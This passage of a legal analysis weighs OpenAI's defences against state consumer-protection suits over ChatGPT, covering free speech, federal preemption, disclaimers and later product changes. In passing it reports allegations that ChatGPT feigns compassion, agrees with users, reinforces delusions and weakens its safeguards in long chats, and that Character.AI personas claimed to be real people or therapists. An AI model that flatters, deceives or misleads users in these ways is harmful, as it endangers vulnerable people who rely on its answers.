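Against claims based on its chatbot's answers, OpenAI could use arguments made by Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over speech said to have caused a suicide or killing. American judges have rejected such claims over video games and role-playing games. Character Technologies also relied on its users' right to receive speech, an argument a court could accept without deciding that a chatbot has rights of its own.

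In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. She also cited Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concern that when a company hands decisions to an AI model, no human may have made an expressive choice.

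FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" in its case overview, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The group has a point, because people use chatbots to read about politics, medicine and religion, and a rule that chatbots' answers are not speech would let governments censor them. The case settled before an appeals court could review the question, so OpenAI can still ask another judge to hold that ChatGPT's answers are protected, perhaps with a fuller explanation of the choices its staff make when they train a model.

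Garcia also brought a deceptive trade practices claim, which is closer to what the attorneys general allege. Some of Character.AI's personas insisted that they were real people, and others carried labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". The judge allowed the claim to continue. The ruling helps the states' allegation that ChatGPT feigns compassion, in which the alleged deception is the chatbot's own words. But ChatGPT's friendly tone is a much vaguer message than a claim to be human, and an order against a tone would come closer to controlling speech.

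The First Amendment gives OpenAI's advertising less protection. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision (1980), it does not protect misleading commercial speech. Scott Circuit Court applied that rule in Kentucky's case against TikTok, and said that the state did not want to dictate which videos the company showed. TikTok had relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered state laws that restricted how platforms moderate content. The Kentucky judge found Kentucky's case different, but said that evidence might later show that the state's claims interfered with protected editorial choices.

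The testing claims are more vulnerable to a constitutional defence, because many of OpenAI's statements about testing were part of a public debate on AI. Altman's Senate testimony was not an advertisement, and punishing a company for what it tells legislators would raise serious constitutional problems. OpenAI could make a similar argument about essays on the future of AI and documents for researchers.

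The California Supreme Court's decision in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) helps the states here. Nike had publicly defended working conditions in its suppliers' factories, partly in press releases and letters to universities. The court treated these statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. An OpenAI blog post that tells ChatGPT's users how carefully the company tests new models looks similar. But the court split 4 to 3, and the decision does not bind judges outside California.

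The strength of OpenAI's First Amendment defence could depend as much on the remedy as on the claim. OpenAI has a much better argument against some of the changes the states want to ChatGPT than against penalties for its marketing. An order to stop ChatGPT agreeing with its users would regulate millions of conversations, some of them about politics or personal beliefs, whereas an order to stop calling ChatGPT reliable for tax advice without evidence would regulate an advertisement.

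### Federal preemption

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law by saying so expressly, by regulating a subject so fully that it leaves no room for the states, or by passing a law that makes it impossible to obey both federal and state law.

After the Florida ruling, OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law defeats a particular claim. The federal judge held that *complete* preemption did not apply. That rare doctrine turns a state claim into a federal one when deciding which court hears it. COPPA offers some basis for OpenAI's argument, because it bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with it. But it covers only children's data, not what OpenAI told adults about medical advice or testing.

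For the wider claims, OpenAI would need a federal law that displaces ordinary consumer protection law when a product uses AI. Federal efforts to limit state regulation have mostly had a different target:

- In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The House of Representatives had passed a version that made an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology.
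- In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws, but leave states free to enforce general laws against fraud and in defence of consumers.

An executive order can direct federal lawyers but cannot repeal a state statute, and recommendations have no legal force until Congress acts on them. The eight states are also relying mainly on general consumer laws, several of them decades old. EPIC, a privacy group, says that "No law has an AI exemption". Though not a court ruling, this describes the usual starting point well, since a company generally needs a specific exemption to escape a general law.

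In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Law.

OpenAI's position is stronger against the court orders the states want. The White House recommended that states not regulate AI development, which it regards as a national matter. If Congress enacted this, OpenAI could use it against Arkansas's request to halt tests of advanced models, though the claim about a misleading advertisement could still survive. Even without such a statute, OpenAI can argue that a judge in Faulkner County should not decide what a California laboratory may build for the whole country.

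A liability shield would go further by protecting AI companies from lawsuits even if they had broken a state law. The RISE Act of 2025, a Senate proposal, would have protected developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products, provided the developers published information about their models. It would not have covered lawsuits over ordinary people's use of ChatGPT at home.

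Congress could write a broader shield and apply it to cases already in court. It did so for gun makers in 2005, ordering courts to dismiss many pending lawsuits. But that law made an exception for companies that knowingly broke a state or federal statute on selling or marketing guns. In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court used the exception to let families of children killed at Sandy Hook sue a rifle manufacturer over its advertising, under the state's unfair trade practices law. The effect of an AI shield on the states' claims would likewise depend on whether Congress exempted deceptive marketing.

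### Warnings and terms of use

In its terms, OpenAI tells users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. It also warns in a shorter notice in the chat window that ChatGPT can make mistakes. OpenAI can use these warnings both as part of a contract with the user and as evidence that a reasonable consumer was not misled.

A defence based on OpenAI's terms of use is weak against a state. In the Raine case, OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. That may help a company dispute what caused an injury. But an attorney general has not agreed to OpenAI's terms, and a user's breach does not make an earlier advertisement true. The Supreme Court similarly held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's agreement to arbitrate disputes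 did not bind a federal agency that had not signed it.

The argument about what consumers understood is much stronger, and OpenAI has already won a case partly on that basis. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host in Georgia sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because she found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's repeated warnings about errors.

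The journalist was unusually well placed to spot the mistake. He had a copy of the real court document, ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open his link, and he soon found that its answer was false. A person asking about chest pain has no such document to check the answer against. The ruling also concerned a single answer, whereas the states object to advertising that encouraged people to rely on ChatGPT. A judge would therefore have to consider the warnings together with the advertisements.

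As a defence, a general warning about mistakes directly addresses errors such as a wrong tax figure, but it gives users very little notice that ChatGPT may reinforce a delusion or that its safeguards may weaken during a long conversation. Opsahl reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings, so the state will presumably argue that the existing ones were too vague or too easy to miss. The warnings have no bearing on whether OpenAI exaggerated its testing.

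OpenAI's disclaimers could even help the states prove that it knew of ChatGPT's limitations, and some of the claims in Arkansas and Kansas depend on knowledge. If OpenAI's lawyers wrote that nobody should use ChatGPT in place of a professional while its marketing staff promoted it as a team of experts, the company can hardly say it was unaware of the limitation.

### Product changes since August 2026

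In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards. It may reduce the need for a court order about teenagers, but it does very little to address the claims about adults.

Whether a company's statement is true depends on the facts when consumers receive it. If OpenAI misled adults about medical advice in 2025, a safer model in 2026 would not undo the violation, and a state could still seek penalties.

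Product changes could still limit how long a violation lasted. Suppose, using invented dates, that OpenAI made the same claim about ChatGPT's reliability every month from January 2025 to December 2026, and that an update in August 2026 made the claim true. A state could seek penalties for the 19 months from January 2025 to July 2026, but not for the last five. OpenAI would need to show that the update fixed the particular problem for adults, so releasing a version for teenagers would not be enough.

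Later changes matter more for injunctions, because injunctions govern future conduct. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the Supreme Court said that a company that has stopped its unlawful conduct may still face an injunction if there is a real danger that it will start again. Judges are often sceptical of a company that improves its behaviour only when it faces a lawsuit. The wider monitoring of its agents that OpenAI announced in October is a reason to narrow any order about testing. But unless OpenAI binds itself to continue the monitoring, a state can reply that the company could reduce it whenever the cost became inconvenient.

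The teenage version might also help the states in an unfairness claim, because it suggests that OpenAI can build a more protective ChatGPT. The rule against using later precautions to prove earlier fault would restrict this argument. OpenAI can also argue that some adults have good reasons to want fewer limits, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about violence. Its best response would therefore be to defend the choice it gave adults, but that defence depends on whether OpenAI told them honestly what they were choosing.
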